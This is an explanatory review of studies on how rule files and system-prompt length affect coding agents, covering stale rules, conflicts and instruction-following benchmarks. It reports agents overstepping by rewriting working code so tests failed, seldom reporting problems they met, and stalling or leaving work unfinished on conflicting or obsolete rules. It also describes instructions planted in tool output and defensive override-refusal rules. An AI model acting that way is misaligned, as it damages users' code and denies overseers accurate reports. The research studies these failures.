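| Pair | No rules | Rule A | Rule B | Both rules | Both, if effects add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
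| 2 | 71.4% | 54.3% | 65.7% | 71.4% | 48.6% |
| 3 | 71.4% | 65.7% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 62.9% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 62.9% | 68.6% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 65.7% |
| Average | 72.0% | 66.9% | 67.4% | 64.6% | 62.3% |

Three pairs came within 10 points of the prediction. In pair 2, each rule seemed harmful alone, but together they did no damage. In pair 1, each rule seemed helpful alone, but the two together did slightly worse than no rules. Zhang and colleagues infer that the effects of individual rules partly cancel out in a large set, which would explain why 18 rules did no worse than one or two. They recommend judging a rule set as a whole instead of testing its rules one by one.

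The averages count somewhat against the view that rules help. On the same tasks, the agent's success rate was 72.0% with no rules, about 67% with one, 64.6% with two and 65.7% with the full set of 18. Zhang and colleagues describe the last figure as comparable to the no-rule runs, which is fair because the difference is only two or three tasks out of 35. But the difference is in the opposite direction from the first experiment, where rules seemed to raise success by up to 14 percentage points. Both results are compatible with rules having almost no effect on whether this agent fixes a bug.

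All of this evidence comes from one agent and one model fixing bugs in Python. Zhang and colleagues cite one supporting result from elsewhere: the company Arize AI reported that rules improved a different coding agent, Cline, by more than 15%. Neither their own evidence nor Arize AI's result shows whether a weaker model would perform as well with 50 rules.

### Information and constraint

A better argument for long instructions is that some tasks can't be done without the information in them. A constraint reduces the number of results that count as success, while information leaves those results unchanged and makes the agent more likely to reach one. For example, "The payments API returns results in pages, so fetch them all" gives an agent a fact it might otherwise learn only by getting a wrong total. The constraints behind SustainScore came from answers the model had already written, so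 they gave it almost no information it needed.

Many instructions both restrict an agent and give it information it needs. An airline's baggage policy, for example, limits what an agent may do for a customer and is the agent's only source for the baggage allowance. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when such a document is missing. Its agents dealt with simulated customers of an online shop and an airline, using tools to read and change a database, with the company's policy in the system prompt. An attempt succeeded if the agent left the database in the one state the policy allowed and gave the customer any information they had asked for. The scoring applied the policy even when the agent had not seen it, so removing the document took away information without changing what counted as success.

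| Model | Shop, with policy → without | Airline, with policy → without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% → 56.8% | 33.2% → 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% → 14.5% | 10.8% → 9.6% |

The shop's rules are close to common sense, and GPT-4o's score fell only 4.4 points without them. The airline's rules are more arbitrary, with allowances that depend on cabin and membership tier, and without them GPT-4o completed two thirds fewer tasks. Removing the airline policy could do little harm to GPT-3.5, which could hardly use it anyway. Both models are now outdated, but a stronger model would still need to be told an airline's baggage allowance.

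Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, report similar gains with newer models. They work at IBM and tested the company's own agent, CUGA, with and without a set of written policies. With Claude Opus 4.5, the policies raised success from 81% to 96% on 27 health-insurance tasks and from 50.0% to 68.5% on 26 back-office tasks. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, success on the back-office tasks rose from 46.2% with no policies to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five.

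These policies told the agent which questions its tools couldn't answer, which services were unreliable, and when to count from detailed records instead of a summary. Success rose with the number of policies because each one supplied guidance the agent lacked. But five policies is far fewer than fifty. The examples also suggest the team wrote the policies with failures on these same tasks in mind, which would make the gains larger than on new tasks. CUGA also enforces some policies in software, outside the prompt, so not all of the gain comes from text.

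### Playbooks that grow with experience

The case for letting instructions accumulate goes furthest in Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, by a different team from *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They argue that people benefit from short generalisations, but that language models do better with long, detailed text and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. Their method, ACE, builds a "playbook" of short entries, such as a strategy, a fact about a tool or a common mistake. It works in a loop:

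1. A model called the Generator attempts a task and notes which entries helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the attempt and draws lessons from what went right and wrong.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or revised entries, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook.

Each entry has counters for how often it helped or harmed, and a separate step removes near-duplicates. In the main experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 played all three roles, so no knowledge could come from a stronger model. The table compares ACE with the unaided model and with GEPA, a method that searches for better prompts and favours short ones. The three benchmarks named in full come from specialised fields. In AppWorld, agents do everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as splitting a bill between roommates.

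| Benchmark | No added context | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4% | 46.4% | 59.4% |
| FiNER (labelling financial terms) | 70.7% | 73.5% | 78.3% |
| Formula (financial calculations) | 67.5% | 71.5% | 85.5% |
| DDXPlus (medical diagnosis) | 75.2% | 76.4% | 90.2% |

ACE also helped a stronger model, raising GPT-5.1 from 54.2% to 60.2% on AppWorld's standard tasks. ACE did not need correct answers on AppWorld, because an agent can see whether its code ran. DeepSeek still reached 57.2% across AppWorld without them. On FiNER, which gives no such signal, a version of ACE that learned during the test without correct answers scored 3.4 points below the unaided model.

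These gains don't show that length itself helps, because the ACE and GEPA prompts also differ in content. However, Zhang, Hu and colleagues do describe a run on AppWorld in which an agent lost most of its notes. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites all of its notes at every step. A single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

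On FiNER, accuracy was 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3% with the playbook limited to 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Raising the limit made almost no difference, though the playbook may never have reached the higher limits. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports better results than ACE with fewer tokens. Its method produced contexts of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, so a fixed length limit would suit some of those tasks and hurt performance on others.

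Wrong entries did little damage. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the Reflector give harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy on FiNER was 76.1%, still 5.4 points above the unaided model. It fell below the unaided model, to 66.7%, only when the advice was harmful at every step. The playbook raised input per AppWorld task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000, though in a test with GPT-5.1 caching covered 91.8% of ACE's input and cut the cost of that input by 82.6%.

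Smaller models benefit much less reliably. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran ACE and two rival methods on three models of roughly 8 billion parameters. On AppWorld, ACE changed the models' success rates by −3.5, −0.4 and +4.4 points, and it lowered one model's score on maths problems by 7.3 points. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the best automatic method significantly beat the best simple prompt in only five. Some of the gains had little to do with knowledge. On multi-hop questions, one model's correct answers had been too wordy for the scoring program, and it gained from learned instructions to be brief.

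These small models wrote their own playbooks, so the results don't contradict the gains with DeepSeek, which has 671 billion parameters. They do suggest that a long set of instructions is worth having only if the person or model writing it has identified what the agent was missing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues limit their own claim in a similar way, noting that multi-hop questions often need only brief guidance and that a puzzle with a fixed strategy may need only one rule.

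Extra detail can even hurt when the agent already has the instructions it needs. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to *τ-bench*, compared its normal policy document with one that spelled out the workflow for each type of task. When the agent also received a correct plan, the more detailed document lowered success for both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

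## The view that conflicting, stale and obsolete rules do the harm

On the third view, fifty rules do little harm if they agree with each other and with the project, but one bad rule can do a lot, even in a file of three. A bad rule may conflict with another rule, be stale (no longer true of the project) or be obsolete (written for a weakness that newer models don't have). If this view is right, fixing a bad rule helps even if the file stays the same length, and deleting good rules doesn't help.

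### Anthropic's shorter system prompt

Thariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

Anthropic staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code and found conflicting instructions within single requests. For example, one instruction was to leave documentation as appropriate, and another was not to add comments. The instructions came from the system prompt, from users and from skills, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work. Shihipar writes that Claude could usually work out what the user wanted but had to think harder to do so. The harm he describes is therefore mostly extra reasoning rather than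 wrong results.

The old system prompt told Claude to write no comments by default, to keep any comment to one short line, and not to create planning documents unless the user asked. Anthropic had added these rules because older models often wrote incorrect comments. It accepted that the rules would be wrong for some users, such as those whose complex code needed longer explanations. The new prompt replaces them with one instruction, "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", which covers comments, naming and idiom. This instruction can't conflict with a project's commenting style because it tells Claude to follow that style.

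The result shows that Claude no longer needed the deleted text, but it doesn't show that the text had been lowering scores. If it had, scores should have risen after the cut, and Shihipar reports no rise. The result fits the second view equally well, because an agent that can handle many rules without harm would also score the same before and after the cut. It fits the strict form of the first view less well, because removing four fifths of the prompt should have freed some capacity for the task.

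Shihipar gives neither the evaluation scores nor the number of tasks, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. A small internal test could miss a change of several points, as the 58-task experiment in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* could have. Anthropic also moved some of the text elsewhere, putting its instructions on code review and verification into skills that Claude loads when it needs them, and its instructions on tools into the tools' descriptions.

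OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding-agent runs and cut total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI calls the ranges directional and doesn't state whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. On a baseline of 60%, a relative gain of that size would be 6 to 9 points. Alongside the figures, OpenAI advises removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the gain may have little to do with having fewer distinct rules. It also recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests, which would show which deletions help.

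### Rules written for older models

An obsolete rule can do harm even when the agent follows it exactly. *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, by Provencher of the team behind Codex, gives several examples. Earlier models needed instructions that encouraged them to run tests, but GPT-6 Astra tests its work anyway, so those instructions can lead to needless testing. A rule to read a stack of documents before every edit is excessive when the edit fixes a typo. Developers whose earlier agents acted without permission may have added strongly worded rules to ask first, and Astra may now stop where those developers would have been happy for it to continue.

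OpenAI has given similar warnings since GPT-5. Its 2025 tip sheet, *GPT-5 for Coding*, says that the instruction "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" could lead GPT-5 to make too many tool calls because the model was already thorough. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers not to carry over every instruction from an older prompt, since instructions that kept earlier models on track can narrow a newer model's search for a solution. *Using GPT-6.2* suggests revisiting instructions like "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra already writes more concisely than earlier models.

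These warnings come from people who watch the models closely, but none includes a measurement. They also suggest that whether a rule is obsolete depends on the model. Provencher notes that contributors to one repository may use different models, and that guidance which helps the smaller Sol or Luna may overconstrain Astra. The same rule in a shared AGENTS.md could therefore help one team member's agent and harm another's.

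### How possible conflicts multiply

Conflict depends partly on the number of rules. Each of `n` rules forms a pair with `n − 1` others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice:

`pairs = n(n − 1) / 2`

Each new rule can conflict with any rule already in the prompt, so the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules make 45 pairs, and 39 rules make 741. If one pair in 500 conflicted, a set of 10 rules would contain 0.09 conflicts on average, and a set of 39 about 1.5. Agents could therefore get worse as files grow, as the first view predicts, even if every rule were harmless by itself.

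The formula overstates the risk of conflict because most pairs of rules concern different topics. A rule about commit messages can't contradict one about database queries. If 39 rules fall into 13 topics of three rules each, and only rules on the same topic can conflict, the number of risky pairs drops from 741 to 39. Grouping the rules by topic in the file also makes related rules easier to compare.

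Some conflicts, however, are hard to find by reading. The blog post *The instruction following cliff* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with one rule to use formal English and another to match the user's style. The rules conflict only when a user writes casually. The model then picks one without reporting the conflict, and may pick differently next time. Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of rules, but they drew the pairs at random instead of choosing rules that contradict each other, so their results don't show how much harm such conflicts do.

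### Stale conventions

A stale rule conflicts with the current state of the project. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after adding them. Stale rules also occur in actively maintained projects. The database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces. For 13 more days, a skill file for agents still described the dashboard as using React 18 and included an instruction to skip React 19 patterns.

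To see what agents do with such rules, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. In each one, all the existing code followed one set of conventions and the rule file required another, for example `print` where the code used `logging`. The agent had to add a feature, which involved four or five choices between the code's convention and the rule file's. There were 16 kinds of choice, and for each kind the two conventions were swapped in some projects, so an agent's own preferences could not explain the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each did every project four times, twice with the rule file alone and twice with one extra sentence, for a total of 320 runs.

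In one sentence, Xu and Wu instructed agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. They put the sentence in the user-level rule file, which an agent loads for all of a developer's projects. Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the rule file and 4.2% matched the code.

| Measure | Claude Code, without → with the sentence | Codex, without → with the sentence |
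|---|---|---|
| Choices that match the existing code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that report the conflict | 79 of 80 → 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 → 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrite existing code | 0 → 0 | 20 of 80 → 0 |
| Runs that pass all tests | 100% → 100% | 78.8% → 100% |

Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time and followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed the modules that still used `logging` and said they went against CLAUDE.md. Codex caused more damage. In a quarter of its runs without the sentence, it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one of them, Codex replaced a set of named constants called `Column` with plain strings, and the tests could no longer import `Column`.

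This is good evidence that a rule's content can matter more than the number of rules. The sentence made the instructions longer, yet the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%, and the agents used slightly fewer tool calls. If every added rule does some harm, this one did far more good than harm.

It is less clear whether the agents were wrong to follow the file. Xu and Wu call the file stale, but a team might equally have just adopted `print` and not yet converted the old code. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tests the opposite case, where the existing code is out of date and the team wants new code to follow a different pattern. Agents succeeded only if their code worked and followed the new pattern.

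| Guidance given to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| One code example of the new pattern | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that the new pattern takes priority | 59 of 60 |

In a second experiment, the agent succeeded 60 times out of 60 whether the rule was in the task description or in the rule file. It followed a single written rule even though all the code in the repository used the old pattern. An agent that always trusted the code would have failed here, but always trusting the rule file fails when the file is stale. Xu and Wu tested their sentence only where the file was the outdated source, so a team halfway through a migration should be careful with it.

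A wrong rule can also be worse than no rule. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues on written coding standards. Agents chose the better implementation in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard prescribed a worse practice. Xu and Wu describe a stale rule that required amounts of money to be floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. The agents followed it even though the existing code stored whole cents.

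### Stale commands and paths

An agent can discover that a rule is stale when the rule names a folder that no longer exists. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three such lines from real repositories: a test command for a folder that had since moved, the old location of a piece of code, and a procedure for adding a component in a folder that had also moved. They introduced 22 small bugs and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them in Claude Code, with the line left stale, deleted or corrected. The table shows how many of the 732 runs used the outdated path.

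| Kind of line | Left stale | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The agents fixed the bug in at least 77 of 80 runs in every condition, so a measure of task success would have shown no harm. They found the right place in 130 of the 133 runs that used a stale path, usually within two calls. The code location had no effect because none of its tasks required the file it named.

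The clearest sign of harm came from the stale test command, with which Sonnet made a median of 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. Even that difference is not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku made fewer calls with the stale line (16.0) than with the corrected one (18.2), but its runs varied too much to show an effect in either direction. Most of the bugs were also small, and stale lines might do more harm on harder tasks.

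More worryingly, the failure often looked like success, because the agents passed the test output through another command to shorten it and the shell reported that second command's status. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check after the fix ran no tests. The agents then noticed and tried again, but an agent in a hurry or with a harder bug might not.

Correcting a stale line sometimes worked better than deleting it, even though correction left the file just as long. With the test command deleted, Sonnet had to find its own way to run the tests, and its median was again 7.8 calls. With the stale line deleted from the procedure, agents still guessed the old folder in a quarter of the runs. Agents mentioned the problem in their final report in only 21 of the 133 runs where they encountered it, and they never edited a rule file, so the next session would start with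 the same stale line.

An agent that follows a stale rule to a missing folder gets an error, or at least an odd result, and can recover. But if it follows a stale rule to use `print` instead of `logging`, the code still works without error, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Model developers generally handle conflicts between sources with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above text returned by tools. Its main purpose is security, since a web page or file may contain planted instructions. Xu and Wu think the hierarchy also explains their result. The model receives the rule file as an instruction but the code as tool output, so training that protects agents from planted text also gives a stale rule priority over current code. Their results fit this explanation, but they would also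 fit an agent that treats any explicit instruction as the team's latest decision.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well 32 model configurations follow the hierarchy. In one typical test, the system prompt forbids the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples. In tests of the lower ranks, a tool's output contains an instruction the user never gave. The scores below are the average share of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked source, over five runs.

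| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

When the user's request didn't conflict with the system prompt, the models passed 96.6% of the tests, so conflict lowers compliance by about 12 points on average. The drop was small for the best models, and newer models have come out since. Compliance also depended on the rule's content. The models followed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time.

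Longer rules sometimes worked better. McCauley and colleagues compared a plain version of each rule with one that added further clauses, including an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. Compliance on direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal the model should give, and compliance fell to 85.0%. Models may just have got the refusal wrong, because passing now required them to both follow the rule and give that exact refusal. Between the second and third versions, DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen3-235B improved from 70.6% to 82.0%.

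Smaller models may not follow the hierarchy at all. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others the source made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system prompt's advantage grew with model size. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user's instruction, and its internal activations showed which instruction it would follow. Shifting those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, but this test covered only four conflicts.

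The hierarchy leaves many of a coding agent's conflicts unresolved because the conflicting instructions have the same rank. This is true of two rules in the same file, and of CLAUDE.md and the user's request, since CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message. These benchmarks also measure which instruction the model follows, and a model could choose correctly every time and still need effort to choose.

### OpenAI's advice on contradictions

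When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it described the model's trouble with vague or conflicting instructions, especially in rule files, as a side effect of better instruction following. A model that ignores half its rules is rarely affected when two of them conflict. The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications* reported OpenAI's warning that GPT-5 took prompts very literally and that contradictions could disrupt its reasoning.

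jc-aiwiki's *OpenAI GPT-5 prompting guide* describes OpenAI's example of conflicting rules, a prompt for scheduling medical appointments. One rule forbade scheduling without the patient's explicit consent, and another required the assistant to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. GPT-5 would use reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the two rather than pick one at random. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) still recommended checking for conflicting instructions as one of the main remedies for unwanted behaviour.

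OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a different symptom in GPT-6 Astra. It says the model is better at following long instructions but also more sensitive to its context, so conflicting guidance in a skill file may make it pause and leave work unfinished. OpenAI strongly recommends auditing skills and files such as AGENTS.md. It also suggests adding a rule that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's, and another that the agent must quote the instruction that caused it to stop. The first rule, like Xu and Wu's sentence, settles a conflict between other rules. The second could help a team find a contradiction that nobody noticed when reading the files.

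The guide for GPT-6.2, the current family, has no separate section on contradictions. They may cause less trouble now, or OpenAI may just have chosen to cover other things. None of the guides since GPT-5.6 gives a figure for how much a contradiction lowers accuracy or increases token use.

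## Does breaking more rules mean doing the task worse?

Much of the evidence against long rule sets comes from benchmarks that give a model more and more rules and measure the share of outputs that follow all of them. That share falls steeply as rules are added, sometimes to zero. Most of these benchmarks don't check whether the model did the task correctly, and the share would fall even if the rules had no effect on each other or on the task. Readers often mistake this drop for a loss of capability.

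### The independence baseline

If a model keeps each rule with probability `p`, and its lapses are independent, it keeps all `n` rules with probability

`P(all n rules kept) = p^n`

| Number of rules | All kept, if p = 98% | All kept, if p = 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 39 | 45% | 82% |
| 80 | 20% | 67% |

Within each column, the model is equally reliable on every rule, so it doesn't get worse at following any of them as rules are added. With 39 rules and `p` at 98%, it breaks an average of 0.78 rules per run, yet more than half of its runs break at least one. Raising `p` to 99.5% would reduce the share of runs that break a rule as much as cutting the file to 10 rules.

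How much rule-breaking matters depends on what a team does with the output. Suppose 70% of an agent's patches pass the tests, about 46% follow all 39 of the team's rules, and the team rejects any patch that breaks a rule. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the team can accept only about 32% of the patches. The team gets less usable work from the agent, even though its ability to fix bugs hasn't changed.

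Interference between rules would make `p` itself fall as `n` grows. When a benchmark reports only all-rules compliance, the nth root of that rate gives a rough estimate of `p`. The estimate is rough because some rules are much harder than others, so a single rule can account for most of the failures. Failures can also cluster, with one run breaking many rules and another none, which makes all-rules compliance higher than `p^n`.

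### IFEval and FollowBench

Each of the roughly 500 prompts in IFEval (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) combines a writing task with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum of 400 words. IFEval doesn't check the content, so a model could score 100% with inaccurate essays. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) points out that IFEval also uses different tasks for different numbers of constraints. A lower score with three constraints than with one could therefore be due to the tasks rather than the number of constraints.

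FollowBench (Jiang et al., 2024) kept the task the same and added one constraint at a time, up to five. Almost all of the 13 models tested did worse with five constraints than with one, according to Kutomanov's review of the field. But FollowBench relies on a language model to judge whether each answer meets its constraints. Its set of mixed constraints, the closest to a real rule file, has only 17 examples for each number of constraints, and models sometimes scored better with more constraints than with fewer.

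### Ten constraints on the same task

Harada and colleagues built ManyIFEval to isolate the effect of the number of constraints. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gave each one 1 to 10 constraints that don't contradict each other and that a program can check. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The last column below is the first raised to the tenth power, which is the result we would expect if `p` had not changed.

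| Model | One constraint alone | Each of ten constraints | All ten | All ten, if p had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 98% | 96% | 64% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 60% |

As the number of constraints rose from one to ten, Claude's rate of following all of them fell by 47 points, but its compliance with each constraint fell by only 2. Most of the 47-point drop comes from having more constraints, which gives Claude more chances to break at least one. Qwen's compliance with each constraint fell by 20 points, so it did get worse at following individual constraints.

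Harada and colleagues tested the baseline more carefully by multiplying the success rates of the particular constraints in each prompt. Across six models, their prediction for ten constraints was off by an average of 34 points when they used rates measured with each constraint alone, but by 2 points when they used rates measured with the other nine present. So lapses were close to independent, but each one became more likely in a longer list.

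Some constraints are much harder than others, which the averages don't show. When given only one constraint, GPT-4o always included a title or avoided commas as required, but it used a particular character the required number of times in only 62% of cases. If that constraint were added to a list of nine easy ones, GPT-4o would fail to follow the full list 38% of the time even if the constraints didn't interfere with each other, and removing any of the easy nine would make no difference.

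With ten constraints, o3-mini met all of them in 53% of its answers at low reasoning effort and 78% at high effort. DeepSeek-R1 went through the constraints one by one in its written reasoning. So at least some of the other models' lapses may come from not checking the constraints, rather than from a fixed limit on how many a model can handle.

### How a judge model inflates the score

Judge models can hide much of this fall. Harada and colleagues scored the same answers with a program and with GPT-4o as the judge.

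| Number of constraints | All met, according to the program | All met, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With ten constraints, the judge's score was three times the program's. The decline between five and ten constraints also looked smaller in the judge's scores, at 16 points compared with 36 in the program's.

A modest error on each constraint is enough to cause this. The tenth root of 21.3% is about 86%, and that of 65.7% is about 96%, so the judge only had to overestimate compliance with each constraint by about 10 points. Errors in the other direction compound too. A judge that wrongly failed 3% of the constraints an output met would mark down about a third of perfect outputs with 13 constraints each. All-rules compliance is very sensitive to the scoring method, so judged results from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

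### Style rules and working code

ManyIFEval has no measure of task success, but Harada and colleagues' second benchmark does. StyleMBPP uses 500 short Python problems, each with tests, and adds between one and six style constraints:

- include the MIT License notice
- indent with two spaces
- give every function a docstring (a short description)
- avoid comparing values with `True`, `False` or `None` using `==`
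- keep lines to 79 characters
- use variable names of at least three letters

As constraints were added, most models became much less likely to follow all of them, but the share of programs that passed their tests stayed roughly level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed every constraint 96% of the time when there was only one, but 1% of the time when there were all six. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 97% to 13%, while GPT-4o fell only to 68%.

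Much of the drop comes from the limit on line length. Claude kept its lines under 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 2% of the time when it was one of six. Harada and colleagues don't explain why, but the MIT License is a likely cause. Its longest line, in the usual layout, has 78 characters. If a model puts the licence in a Python comment, the added `#` and space make that line 80 characters long.

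Claude's other scores fit this explanation. If the benchmark chose constraints evenly, the licence and the line limit appear together in two thirds of the prompts with five constraints. A model that always failed on that pair could fully satisfy at most a third of those prompts, and Claude satisfied 29%. The curve may therefore mostly reflect how often this pair came up, rather than the number of constraints. The model could have satisfied both constraints by wrapping the licence text differently. A team with this problem could fix it by rewording one rule, and would gain little by deleting the other four.

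StyleMBPP has some limits as evidence about task success. Its problems are simple, and six constraints are far fewer than most rule files contain. It also has no condition without constraints, so its results would not show a loss that appears with the first constraint, as most of the loss did in the SustainScore maths tests.

### From 10 constraints to 500

Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) went much further in IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. IFScale reports the share of the words that appear, so it measures `p` directly. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500. As Kutomanov summarises the results, compliance declined in three ways:

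- Threshold: o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly.
- Linear: GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily.
- Exponential: GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost the most early on.

With hundreds of constraints, `p` clearly falls. For the models with a threshold, though, a result at 500 required words is weak evidence about a file of 40 rules. IFScale also doesn't show whether the reports got worse. It reran the prompt whenever a model returned a plain list of words, refused, or wrote a report that a judge model found incoherent. A rise in incoherent reports would suggest that the constraints were harming the task, but the compliance score leaves those reports out.

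*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports results for newer models. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote short essays under 10 to 160 constraints. Five constraints were the same every time: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and no exclamation marks. Each of the others required or banned a single word. The table shows the share of Claude Sonnet 5's essays that followed every constraint, based on 160 essays at each number of constraints. The last two columns are calculated from that share, assuming that lapses are independent.

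| Constraints | All met | All met, if p had stayed as it was with 10 | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 59.9% | about 95% or less |

The baseline explains only a small part of the fall here. The single-word constraints are easier than the five fixed ones and make up more of the list as it grows, so without interference the average `p` should have risen. Eliav also found that the score on the five fixed constraints alone reached its floor by the time the list had 80 constraints, so the model became worse at following constraints that had not changed.

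Eliav concludes that developers should redesign a prompt once it has about 40 simultaneous instructions, which makes sense if every instruction is essential. But an estimated `p` of 96.5% means Claude broke only about 1.4 of the 40 constraints per essay, and many teams could accept that if the broken ones were about wording.

The format of the list and its place in the prompt made no consistent difference. Moving 160 constraints from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini.

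Nobody scored the quality of the essays, but Gemini sometimes failed to produce one. When 40 or more constraints were written as prose or in a table, its visible answer often contained only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. This is one of the few direct signs in these studies that handling the rules can keep a model from doing the task. The problem may be specific to Gemini, because the other four models' compliance at 40 and 80 constraints differed by at most 2.5 points between these formats and plain text.

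### Interference or a harder task

A fall in `p` still doesn't prove that a model is overloaded. Kutomanov objects that the constraints in most of these benchmarks all apply to the same piece of writing, so each new one reduces the number of acceptable answers. It is harder to keep an essay within a word limit when it must contain dozens of given words, for a person as well as for a model. The task gets harder as constraints are added, and the benchmarks can't distinguish that effect from a limit in the model.

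Kutomanov's own test avoids the problem. The model receives a list of replacement rules, such as `lake -> stone`, and a meaningless text made of common nouns, which it must copy with the replacements made. Each rule applies to a different word, so in principle following one never makes another harder to follow. A program checks every replacement. The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with 1 to 256 rules, and covered 642,430 replacements in 2,958 requests.

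Accuracy still fell as the list grew. With other conditions held fixed, each doubling of the number of rules multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65. One doubling would lower a model's accuracy from 99% to about 98.5%, or from 95% to about 92.5%. Position caused almost no extra loss of accuracy for the first eight rules in a list, but accuracy was noticeably lower for rules near the end of a long list. This is good evidence of interference in an old, small model, because adding rules didn't make any single replacement harder in itself.

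Kutomanov summarises the result as an "instruction capacity" of about 37 rules at 95% correct, or about 18 when every word in the text needs replacing. The calculation adds up the penalties for every position in the list, although each penalty affects only the rule in that position. As Kutomanov explains, the capacity therefore doesn't mean that one replacement in twenty goes wrong with 37 rules. According to the fitted equation, GPT-4o mini would still make almost every replacement correctly with 37 rules if the text were short and few words needed replacing. The capacity may be useful for comparing models, but it isn't a safe maximum for a rule file.

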